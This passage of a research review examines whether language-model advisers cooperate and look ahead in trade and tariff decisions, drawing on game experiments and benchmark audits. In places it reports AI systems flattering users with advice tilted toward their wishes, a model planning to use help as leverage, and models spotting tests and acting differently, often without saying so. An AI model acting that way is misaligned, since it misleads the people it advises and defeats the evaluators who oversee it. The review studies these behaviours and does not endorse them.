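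Gemini usually recommended a threat when that was available as a middle option. A minister who leaves out the middle option may therefore get more aggressive advice. In scenarios that included a threat option, the small Llama model recommended force about 26 percentage points more often than the larger version.

The high rate of cooperation could reflect either foresight or agreeableness. In one scenario, a country is considering a trade agreement on cars that would lower prices, but unions fear it would send jobs abroad. The model can recommend rejecting the deal because of domestic politics or joining it for the lower prices. The scenario does not specify how long the agreement would last or how the partner would respond to a refusal, so a model has little information about the future to consider.

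The published cooperation rates also combine recommendations about joining, breaking and enforcing agreements, so the minister cannot use them to find out how often a model recommended breaking a promise.

Models recommended non-cooperation somewhat more often to China, Russia and India than to the United States and Britain. The results were mostly similar when the researchers used only scenarios that applied to all five countries. A model might therefore give two governments different advice about the same breach, even if both had the same amount to lose later.

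### Why a model might tell leaders what they hope to hear

The benchmark's questions did not include the asker's opinion, but a minister usually has one. Yarhi-Milo (2026), a political scientist who has studied reputation in military disputes, warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?* that AI may amplify leaders' biases by returning their own assumptions "with the authority of objective analysis". In the steel case, a minister who assumes that the neighbour will not retaliate might receive a polished memo built on that assumption.

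Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, offer a theory of how this could happen. In their model, an AI advises a person and has better information than that person about a fact that matters to the decision. Its objective includes both accuracy and the person's perceived welfare, which gives it an incentive to tilt its advice towards what the person would like to believe.

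Suppose the minister hopes that the neighbour will not retaliate, and the AI understates the risk. A minister who doesn't expect this may take the AI's reassurance as evidence that the risk is low. One who does expect it can correct for the predictable part of the bias, but still learns less, because the AI's answers vary less with the facts. For example, if the AI calls the risk "moderate" whether the true probability is 40% or 70%, the minister can't tell from the answer which it is.

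The tilt matters most when a person's wishes and beliefs conflict. A minister who wants the tariff but fears retaliation is easier to mislead than one who wants it and already believes it is safe, since the latter has little to gain from reassurance. Egorov and Sonin also find that better-informed people receive more informative and less tilted advice, so a trade specialist might get a better answer than a minister who turned to AI for lack of expertise.

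Their theory suggests testing an adviser by varying the minister's wishes and beliefs independently while keeping the facts about the neighbour fixed. If the adviser's estimate of the risk of retaliation falls when only the minister's wishes change, the adviser is tailoring its answer to those wishes.

Some tilts may be easier to correct in practice than the theory implies. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model was given a number between 0 and 1 that the receiver of its advice could not see. The receiver wanted to guess the number exactly, while the model did best if the guess was too high by a set amount. When that amount is 0.12, standard theory predicts that the model can credibly convey only whether the number is above or below 0.26, because the receiver would discount anything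 more precise.

Under the basic prompts, the models instead tended to report the guess that would best serve their own interests, which was higher than the true number. If the true number was 0.60, for example, a model would report about 0.72. A receiver who knew the size of the exaggeration could subtract 0.12 and recover the truth. A minister would find this harder because nobody would state the size. Exaggerating in one's own interest is also different from telling users what they want to hear.

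### Choosing between a human and an AI adviser

Human advisers can distort advice too, and leaders sometimes choose them for reasons other than competence. Egorov and Sonin argue in *Dictators and Their Viziers* that competent advisers are dangerous to a dictator because they are better at judging which plotters to support. Weak rulers therefore tend to hire loyal but mediocre advisers. An AI model with no political ambitions could give such a ruler competent advice without that danger.

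Together, the two theories suggest that a leader who replaces a human adviser with AI may no longer have to sacrifice competence for loyalty, but may get an adviser with a reason to please. Neither theory compares human advisers with AI, so this conclusion extends both. Elected ministers also have less to gain from the change than dictators do, because they have less to fear from competent officials.

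A leader can also consult several advisers. Migrow, Park and Squintani study how a leader should choose among candidates who differ in political alignment, competence and information. Asking one model the same question ten times is a poor substitute for asking ten officials, because the officials have different sources of information. A trade official may have heard the neighbour's negotiators threaten retaliation, while a diplomat may know that the third country is worried.

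### Does flattery change decisions?

Experiments confirm that models flatter their users, but results differ on how much harm this does. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., 2026) found that models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did when asked for personal advice. In experiments on real conflicts between people, flattering AI made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. If it affected ministers in the same way, a trade dispute could last longer than the original breach warranted.

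The people in that comparison were crowdsourced and had little reason to please anyone. A minister's own officials might flatter more, so the 49% figure may overstate the difference between AI and a ministry.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared AI advice with no advice and found a more reassuring result. In March 2026, about 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided without advice or talked for about three minutes with a chatbot running GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o. By default, their opening message included this leaning.

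The chatbots favoured the participants' leanings. According to the paper's estimates, a typical argument for a participant's leaning came up in about 40% of conversations, and a typical argument against it in about 25%. Even so, the conversations moved people away from their initial leanings on average. People who had leaned in opposite directions made choices that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chatbot. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbots to push these choices further apart.

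Another version of the chatbot was instructed to make participants feel confident in their leanings. It raised a typical opposing argument in only about 15% of conversations, and its advice moved people away from their leanings less. But even this version did not push choices significantly further apart than no advice did.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbots supplied enough useful information to outweigh the flattery. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary version made participants more accurate. An argument that comes up only a quarter of the time can still help someone who would not have thought of it.

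These findings are compatible with the ones about personal conflicts. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the earlier research compared a flattering chatbot with one instructed not to flatter, and flattering advice could be worse than candid advice but still better than none. For a ministry, the comparison with candid advice is more relevant, because a minister already has officials who can raise the risk of retaliation. If a model replaces them and mentions that risk only a quarter of the time, the minister will be worse informed.

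Longer conversations may also be riskier than three-minute ones. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a theoretical study led by Kartik Chandra of MIT, which found that a flattering chatbot can lead even a perfectly rational user into delusional beliefs. A minister who works with the same assistant for months may resemble that user more than a participant in a short experiment does.

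### Advice to people playing games

Two of Conlon and Schwardmann's 30 tasks, a prisoner's dilemma with a randomly chosen partner and a three-person public goods game, resemble the games that researchers have had models play. In the public goods game, each person could pay into a shared pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.2 and split equally. Each dollar paid in returned 40 cents to every player, so the contributor lost 60 cents while the group as a whole gained 20 cents.

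Participants made each of these decisions only once, so partners could not retaliate later and nobody had a reputation to protect. A chatbot therefore had no reason to mention retaliation or reputation. The two tasks can test whether AI advice makes people more cooperative, but not whether the advice accounts for long-term consequences.

A repeated version of the game could test whether a model's advice is far-sighted, by giving the advice to only some players and varying the probability of another round. If it is, the advised players' cooperation should depend more strongly on that probability than the other players' cooperation does. Researchers could also compare players who ask the model how to win the current round with players who ask it what to do. The first group would resemble the people who asked chatbots for an easy tariff formula, because their question also leaves out the future.

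## What makes a language model more or less far-sighted?

The same model can cooperate for the long term in one experiment and pursue immediate gains in another. The difference depends on the goal researchers give it, whether it reasons before answering, what information it sees and the rules of the game. A ministry can choose the first three for its own adviser, but it needs other states' consent to change the rules.

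### The stated goal

Whether an instruction to maximise points makes a model short-sighted depends on which points count. An adviser asked to maximise this year's steel revenue should recommend the higher tariff, while one asked to maximise national income over twenty years might not. An instruction to cooperate, by contrast, favours cooperation even when little future remains. Some prompts combine both instructions. One prompt in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) told models to maximise their score but also to cooperate "whenever possible", so a model that cooperates more under that prompt may only be following instructions.

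*SODE* (2026) comes closer to isolating foresight, because it compares the same game with and without wording that stresses the long term. The wording made a reasoning model cooperate more, and more steadily, with a generous partner. It did not simply make the model agreeable, because cooperation with an extortionate partner collapsed quickly with or without it. The wording made little difference to a model trained to follow instructions without lengthy reasoning.

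Telling a model what attitude to take has a larger effect but reveals less about foresight. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares strategies that four models produced when asked to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral. Two neutral strategies from the same model cooperated with each other at least 88% of the time. Two aggressive ones cooperated 0% of the time for Claude 4.6, 1% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) found that the setting can matter too. One early model tended to cooperate more when a game was about friends sharing or about international relations than in other settings, though the difference was not always significant.

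Giving a model a long-run goal does not always sustain cooperation. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models to aim for long-term rewards and gave each round a 99% chance of leading to another. Cooperation still declined in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as the models saw more of their shared history. Asking a model to consider the long term can also introduce the model's own opinions, as it did for the trustees in Fulay and colleagues' experiment.

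Goals also affect how a model judges other parties. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) found that models largely agreed when judging behaviour towards people in good standing, but disagreed about behaviour towards people with bad reputations. Prompts that stated a goal were particularly effective at shifting the models' judgements. Two ministries could therefore get different answers about whether the neighbour's retaliation against the steel tariff was justified.

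### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

Two experiments from 2025 suggested that models become more selfish when they reason. In Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o played a public goods game with three others. Each player could keep 100 points or put them into a pot, which the researchers doubled and split equally among all four. A contributor therefore got back only 50 of its 100 points, while the group as a whole gained 100.

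GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it first wrote out 15 reasoning steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer lowered its contributions by 58%. Li and Shirado then compared reasoning models with similar models that answered directly, running each game 100 times:

| Models compared (direct / reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma: direct | Prisoner's dilemma: reasoning | Public goods: direct | Public goods: reasoning |
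|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / extended thinking | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

These were single rounds, in which a far-sighted player with no reputation to protect would also defect. The drop therefore shows that reasoning made most of these models less agreeable, but not necessarily short-sighted.

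A ten-round version is more informative. Each player ends a round with 200 points if all four contribute and 100 if nobody does, while a lone free rider gets 250. Grim trigger can therefore sustain cooperation when the continuation probability is at least (250 − 200) / (250 − 100), or one-third. Groups of four o1 players contributed only about 20% of the time and earned less than a fifth as much as groups of four GPT-4o players. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by contributing less.

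However, Li and Shirado deliberately did not tell players at the start that the game would repeat. Their prompt described future interaction as "uncertain", and the players learned only after each round that they would play again. A model that assumed each round was the last would have been wrong, but it could not have calculated a better answer because the instructions didn't include the probability of another round.

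*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) let models punish free riders. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Players could join a group without sanctions, or one whose members could spend 1 token to take 3 from another member or to give another member 1. In each round, every player had 20 tokens to keep or contribute. The researchers multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members.

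In a group of seven, contributing 20 tokens returns about 4.6 to the contributor, so a free rider saves about 15.4. Other members can cancel that gain by spending 6 tokens on punishment, which takes away 18. The prompt gave no goal, and these were the results:

| Model | Reasoning model? | Average contribution out of 20 | Contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 18.7 | 0% |
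| GPT-4o mini | No | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 69% |

People in an earlier experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average. They punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse. Llama's cooperation therefore did not depend on frequent punishment of the kind that supports agreements in trade theory. Players' labels changed every round, so a player could not build a personal reputation.

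The average contribution of o3-mini rose with its reasoning effort, which complicates the conclusion that reasoning reduces cooperation. However, the high-effort result comes from a single run and includes much more free riding.

### Do newer models behave the same way?

In single-round games, the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models has largely closed because both now defect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash nearly always defected. Gemini did so whether its reasoning was on or off.

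The older GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of Tewolde and colleagues' games, but contributed only about 20% of the time in their public goods game. Li and Shirado had found rates of 95% and 96% for GPT-4o in similar games. Tewolde and colleagues asked the model to maximise its points and to reason step by step, which may explain much of the difference.

Newer reasoning models can cooperate when a game is repeated. In the 20-round games run by de Melo and colleagues, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% of the time with extortionate ones. A model's developer may now matter more than reasoning, since Affonso found that the developer was the best predictor of how often a model cooperated.

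Reasoning models also differ in what they reason about. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examined models' private reasoning in tasks where they lost nothing by helping others. OpenAI's o3 planned to withhold help or use it as leverage in 39% of its recorded thoughts, compared with 0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. A ministry therefore cannot tell whether an adviser will consider the neighbour's response just from knowing that it is a reasoning model.

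### Showing who gains

Information can help a model anticipate a response. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), three copies of Qwen3-Next-80B each represented a different group and tried to get the most for it. One asked for a plan, another chose the one plan that went to a vote, and all three voted. If any of them voted no, every group got its fallback payoff.

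One game offered these choices:

| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group | Groups that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
| Plan the proposer chose | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 |

The proposer chose the plan that would give its own group 77 points. The requesting group would have lost 9 points under that plan, so its representative voted no, and the proposer's group got 41. The other compromise would have given the proposer's group 57. The proposer had looked at its own payoffs without working out how the next player would respond.

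Ali ran 60 such games twice, once showing the proposer the last column and once hiding it. The proposer otherwise saw the same information, including a reminder that all three votes were necessary. Showing the column raised the number of offers that benefited everyone from 6 to 31. The voters never saw the column, but they approved all 37 of these offers. The representative of the group that stood to lose vetoed each of the other 83.

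The extra column improved the result greatly, but the model still offered a plan that benefited everyone only about half the time. Choosing at random would have done about as well, since two of the four plans benefited everyone. Always offering the requested plan would have worked in all 60 games. The improvement also may not have required foresight, since a proposer could simply have chosen a plan marked "3".

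In another part of the study, Ali gave GPT-4.1 a more direct hint by stating the number of groups that would gain and telling it to assume that representatives vote for gains and against losses. In 12 conflicts where every vote was necessary, the model then proposed a compromise nine times, compared with once under the standard instructions, although nobody voted on these proposals.

Requiring unanimity protected groups from losses but did little to improve the proposals. In GPT-4.1's conflict games, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, each at one group's expense. Only two passed when every vote was necessary, and both benefited everyone. Treaties resemble unanimous votes because each state can refuse to sign. An official could apply the same idea by giving the adviser a table of what the neighbour and the third country would gain or lose under each tariff.

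### When a longer record does harm

More information about the past can reduce cooperation. Liu and colleagues varied how many earlier rounds each model could see, from none to 80, while copies of the model played each other for up to 500 rounds. With no record, many models defected, since they could not tell how their partners had behaved. Cooperation usually rose when models could see a few rounds, but often fell when they could see more. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it saw two rounds and 21% when it saw 80.

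The content of the record seems to matter more than its length. In a game of trust with 80 visible rounds, the researchers replaced all but the latest two with invented rounds of cooperation, and cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested.

A history of frequent defection is a good reason for caution, but when there is a 99% chance of another round, trying to restore cooperation is worth some risk.

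Reasoning often made the decline worse. In the game of trust with 80 visible rounds, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated every time when it answered directly but only 7% of the time when it reasoned first. *Coopshift* (2026) adds that post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, makes the problem worse. A record can still help if it shows what worked, as TACTIC's notes on earlier deals did in TradeWar.

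Liu and colleagues also trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about the long term. The examples came from a public goods game, yet they improved cooperation in all four games. With 80 visible rounds, cooperation rose from 50% to nearly 100% in the public goods game and from 35% to 100% in the game of trust. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to look ahead. The researchers could distinguish these explanations by making another round unlikely and checking whether the trained model then defects.

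### Four ways to change the game

Tewolde and colleagues left the models alone and changed the rules. Their benchmark, CoopEval, has four games:

| Game | Choice | Each player's payoff if all cooperate | Each player's payoff if all defect | Payoff from exploiting cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate or defect | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Traveller's dilemma | Two sellers name a price from 2 to 5, and the lower price wins customers | 5 | 2 | 6 |
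| Trust game | An investor decides whether to entrust more money, and a partner decides whether to share the proceeds | 10 | 4 | 20, for the partner |
| Public goods game | Three players decide whether to contribute | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |

The researchers tested each game as a single round and under four mechanisms, which the prisoner's dilemma can illustrate.

**Repetition** keeps the same players together, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. Defecting against grim trigger gains 1 point now and loses 1 point in every later round, of which there are four on average.

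With **reputation**, a player gets a new partner each round, and that partner can see the player's record. The arithmetic is the same if future partners punish defection, but the player must rely on strangers to do so. In one version, players saw only their partner's recent rounds. In another, they also saw the records of the partner's earlier partners, which can show whether a defection was a justified punishment.

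**Mediation** lets players hand their move to a mediator whose plan is public. A good mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. These are one player's payoffs:

| Own choice | Other player delegates | Other player cooperates independently | Other player defects independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate independently | 0 | 2 | 0 |
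| Defect independently | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better than defecting if the other player delegates too.

**Contracts** change the payoffs. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects must pay the other 2 points. If the other player cooperates, defecting now earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, while cooperating earns 2. If the other player defects, cooperating earns 0 + 2 = 2 points, while defecting earns 1 because the two payments cancel. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the other player does.

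The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves, then voted on which proposal to use. A contract took effect only if every player signed it. Tewolde and colleagues excluded cheap talk because it leaves defection as the best move in a single round, although it raised cooperation in some earlier experiments.

### What worked best

Six models played in every combination: the four recent versions already named, GPT-4o, and Qwen3-30B. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation they achieved. 0% is the payoff from universal defection, and 100% is the payoff from full cooperation. The figures for individual games are calculated from the average payoffs.

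| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods game | Traveller's dilemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 9% | 3% | 6% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 89% | 33% | 36% | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 67% | 17% | 4% | 32% |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 36% | 43% | 10% | 2% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 81% | 47% | 67% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 78% | 88% | 71% | 80% |

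The contrast between single and repeated rounds is good evidence of foresight. The researchers told the same models to maximise their own points in both, and the recent models cooperated far more when they expected to meet again. Their written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs and the other players' likely strategies, not kindness.

The success of contracts and mediation is weaker evidence of foresight. A good contract makes cooperation the best choice in the present round, so even a short-sighted player should cooperate after signing. These mechanisms can therefore make an agreement safer when the models involved cannot be relied on to look ahead.

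Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed, although Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four mechanisms can support it in theory. Under reputation, models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with strangers who had no record. They also earned less in the prisoner's dilemma when the game was likely to last longer. When models saw only their partner's record, average payoffs fell from 1.54 at a continuation probability of 0.7 to 1.32 at 0.9, whereas a far-sighted player's payoffs would have risen. With repetition, payoffs were similar at both probabilities, but this is not evidence against foresight because both are above the threshold of 0.5.

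The researchers also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that scored best. The models that became common achieved at least 99% of the possible gain under repetition, mediation and contracts, but only 2% without any mechanism.

### Which remedies could states use?

The program running CoopEval collected every contract payment automatically, but no such program exists for treaties. If the minister can raise the steel tariff and then refuse to pay compensation, the contract adds no deterrent beyond the neighbour's threat to end cooperation.

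Repetition is the most practical mechanism for two neighbours because it needs no outside enforcement. It worked almost as well as contracts in the prisoner's dilemma and better than contracts in the trust game. It worked less well in the three-player public goods game, which suggests that agreements among several countries may need more support. Governments can strengthen repetition by avoiding fixed end dates and splitting a large exchange of concessions into smaller steps, so that each side always has something left to lose.

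States can also publicise breaches, but CoopEval gives little reason to expect models to use the record well without help, since adding earlier partners' records made the results worse. A short finding from a neutral body on who broke the agreement and whether the retaliation was justified might be easier for models to use than a long history.

Mediation would require governments to give up some control. For example, two neighbouring countries could let a joint commission set both their steel tariffs. The commission would keep both tariffs low while both governments take part and raise both if either leaves. If leaving requires notice, the commission can raise the other country's tariff on the day a government withdraws, so that government never gets a round in which only its own tariff is high. But a government could ignore the notice period, and its only punishment would then be the loss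 of later cooperation.

A deposit comes closest to an enforceable contract. Before the agreement starts, each government could place money with an institution it doesn't control, and lose that money if a breach is proven. Sellers lost their stakes in a similar way in Lei and colleagues' market. With the usual payoffs, a deposit worth more than 2 points would remove the minister's gain from a one-round breach, though an import surge could require a larger one.

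## How far can the experiments be trusted?

To show whether a model looks ahead, an experiment must have the model play the game as described and record only choices the model made itself. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, found failures of both kinds when they checked their own March 2026 paper against the raw transcripts. Seven models had played 1,855 games, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages before each move and the usual payoffs.

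### A prediction for the wrong game

According to the first version of the paper, each prisoner's dilemma lasted a random number of rounds from 7 to 15, and the players knew the maximum. Far-sighted players would defect in every round, because backward induction can start from round 15 even though the game may end sooner.

Every game ran for exactly 15 rounds, but the prompt showed only the current round number. Players can't use backward induction if they don't know a last possible round. A player who puts the chance of another round above the 0.5 threshold can gain by cooperating with a partner who punishes defection, while one who expects the game to stop soon should still defect. The models had to estimate this chance, so both cooperation and defection are consistent with theory.

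They cooperated in 89% to 95% of the moves they actually made. This would have been evidence against foresight under the published rules, but it is consistent with both foresight and agreeableness under the real ones.

Hiding the ending may have made GPT-5 mini more cooperative. It cooperated only 6% of the time in Affonso's games, where the prompt announced the last round. In Pechon-Elkins and Chun's prisoner's dilemma, where the ending was hidden, it must have cooperated more than half the time, because the genuine defections by all seven models combined numbered fewer than half of its moves. The messages between players could also explain the difference.

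### Empty answers recorded as choices

The paper's other main fault was that it limited each answer to 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Some reasoning models reached the limit before giving a move, and the software then recorded a fixed move without marking it as a substitute. In the prisoner's dilemma that move was defection, and it accounted for 78% of Kimi K2's record. The first version had credited Kimi K2 with "strategic defection timing", and another reader might have taken the same record as evidence of one-shot reasoning.

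These substitutes also made cooperation appear to fall from 90% to 76% during the game. Among real answers, it fell only from about 95% to 90%. The audit changed several other results:

| Measure | First version | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Bluffing with a low number | Settled near a theoretical rate of 34% | The theoretical rate is 67%, and real answers averaged 48% to 64%, depending on the round |
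| Link between bluffing and judging a partner's confidence | Strong trade-off | Only four models have usable data on both |
| Auction used as a control | Unrelated to the other skills | The software had replaced 89% of Kimi K2's bids with the theoretically ideal bid |
| Converging on the same word | A measure of skill | Both players always got the same score, so the game cannot rank models |

In the bluffing game, each player received a secret number from 1 to 6 and claimed that number or a higher one, and the other player could challenge the claim. Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculated an equilibrium in which players with a 1 or 2 always bluff and the rest never do, so two-thirds of players with a low number (1 to 3) bluff. The original figure of 34% came from payoffs that the software did not use. The recorded bluffing rate matched that figure largely because the substitute moves were never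 bluffs.

This fault is especially likely to affect comparisons between reasoning models and other models, because a tight token limit mainly prevents reasoning models from giving an answer. Affonso allowed up to 16,384 tokens for the models classed as "thinking" models, so the problem is less likely there.

### Famous games and familiar words

A model that recognises the prisoner's dilemma may respond to its vocabulary instead of its payoffs. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, tested this by disguising the game in steps. Four older open models played copies of themselves for 50 rounds, answering without written reasoning. The incentives were equivalent in every version, but cooperation rates changed:

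| Version | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game named, actions called Cooperate and Defect | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Game not named, same action names | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Game not named, actions called Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models' perfect cooperation depended on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". In six new dilemmas with random payoffs and neutral labels, these models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time. The smallest model defected mainly when it saw the game's name, so familiarity with a game can make a model look selfish as well as cooperative.

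A memorised pattern can also look like foresight. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) changed the payoffs of a ten-round game so that cooperating always earned more. Qwen3-32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of last rounds, even though this lost it points. Gemini 3 Pro's sudden defection in the last round of Affonso's games could partly have the same cause. Affonso labelled the actions with random pairs of letters, which removes the loaded words but does not stop a model from recognising the payoffs.

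Asking a model to name the game is a poor check because, in Bin Tareaf's tests, a model's ability to do so did not predict how it played.

### Small changes in wording

Even the order of the options can matter. When Bin Tareaf swapped only the order of the two actions, Qwen3-14B's cooperation fell by 58 percentage points and Llama 3.1's by 40. Such large effects were uncommon. Changes to a prompt's form, such as showing a player's description as a table, significantly altered behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes to its content, such as describing the player as self-interested, did so in 56 of 111.

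Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that some models are more sensitive to wording than others. GPT-4o mini bluffed with 8% of its low numbers when the prompt used a story about claims and challenges, and with 65% to 67% when it described the same rules more plainly. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed with 58% to 59% regardless of the wording. The plainer prompts also showed the range of permitted claims in each round, which may have made the option of bluffing more obvious to GPT-4o mini.

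### Older and smaller models

Bin Tareaf's twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Qwen1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-7B are the same size and come from the same developer, but the first cooperated in 7% of its moves and the second in all of them. Size can also matter, since in Affonso's games Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and its larger models 69% to 72%.

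Cooperation has risen across model generations at some developers and fallen at others, so nobody can predict a new model's behaviour by extending a trend. Affonso also ran only one trial per setting on the largest models tested, so their individual rates are imprecise.

### Models that suspect a test

Models are good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed records of both kinds to 12 models. Given one record of each, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

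A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters for these experiments only if it changes the model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of dangerous tasks when its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% when it did not. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because the tasks that prompted it may have differed in other ways. In one case, a model guessed that following a hazardous instruction was the expected response in the test, and followed it.

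Researchers cannot rely on models to mention that they suspect a test. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, but mentioned them unprompted only 2.3% of the time.

In a tariff game, a model that suspects it is being tested might cooperate to make a good impression, or defect because no real country would suffer. Comparing the same model under two continuation probabilities partly addresses this problem, because a suspicion that affects both conditions equally cannot explain a difference between them. The comparison helps less if the model infers what the experimenter is testing.

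### Few tests of foreign policy itself

Even a trustworthy result from a game may be weak evidence about how an AI would advise a minister. In July 2026, Pozniak and Sania reported that they had screened 79,954 records and found only 12 papers that evaluate AI for foreign policy. Five concern real-world subjects such as military decisions and territorial disputes, six use the board game Diplomacy, and one uses a game like Civilization. None of the 12 titles mentions trade.

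The true number is probably somewhat higher. Pozniak and Sania screened only titles and abstracts, and governments may have run classified tests. The list also omits Jensen and colleagues' benchmark of foreign-policy decisions, which Pozniak and Sania cite elsewhere in their paper.

They give three reasons why statecraft is hard to benchmark. First, it is hard to represent, because a government has countless possible moves and can renegotiate the rules. The minister could replace the steel tariff with a quota, a subsidy or an offer on fishing rights. Second, the right answer is hard to infer, because governments hide what they want and mislead each other, and nobody can observe what would have happened under a different policy. Third, success is hard to define when a government has several goals, because choosing how to weigh them is partly a political decision.

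Pozniak and Sania therefore propose testing bounded tasks whose results a human would combine:

| Stage | Task | What a test could score |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Map the actors, their interests and constraints | Coverage, sources and omissions |
| Analysis | Detect signs of escalation | Accuracy of stated confidence, false alarms |
| Strategy | List policy options | Trade-offs, legality and less escalatory alternatives |
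| Execution | Review draft wording | Accurate citations, ambiguities and obligations |
| Monitoring | Track compliance with an agreement | Consistency over time, handling of conflicting sources |

In the steel case, examiners would mark down a map of actors that left out the third country, even if they disagreed about the best tariff. Pozniak and Sania would also compare humans alone, models alone and the two working together. However, testing tasks separately can miss a failure to connect them. For example, a model might put the third country on its map and then fail to account for it when listing the options.

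### An experiment that would separate the three hypotheses

Neither TradeWar, where software carries out the signed deals, nor Chupilkin's security game, which ends at the first attack, can show how a model weighs the later punishment of a breach. A tariff game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 could do so if the experimenter varied three conditions:

- The chance of another round with the neighbour is either 0.25 or 0.75.
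- The record of a breach is either private or public.
- The model either advises the minister or sets the tariff itself.

This gives eight combinations, or cells. In each one, the neighbour starts with a low tariff and answers a breach with a permanently high one. When dealings with the neighbour end, the country always meets one new partner under the same rules. If the record is public, the new partner starts with a high tariff against a country that has breached. The prompt explains all this and asks for the highest expected total over both relationships. The hypotheses then predict these first-round choices, whether the model advises or acts:

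| Chance of another round | Record | One-shot reasoning | Far-sighted reasoning | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Private | Breach | Breach | Keep |
| 0.25 | Public | Breach | Keep | Keep |
| 0.75 | Private | Breach | Keep | Keep |
| 0.75 | Public | Breach | Keep | Keep |

A one-shot reasoner breaches in all eight cells, an agreeable model in none, and a far-sighted model in two. When the continuation probability is 0.75, a breach gains 2 points now but loses an expected 6 with the neighbour. At 0.25, the expected loss is only about 0.7 points, so a private breach leaves the country about 1.3 points ahead. If the breach is public, the country also gets 1 point instead of at least 3 in the first round with the new partner, which more than cancels that gain.

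The experiment could also detect partial foresight. A model that breaches whenever the future is short, even in public, accounts for the neighbour's retaliation but not for reputation. One that breaches whenever the record is private, even if the future is long, accounts only for reputation.

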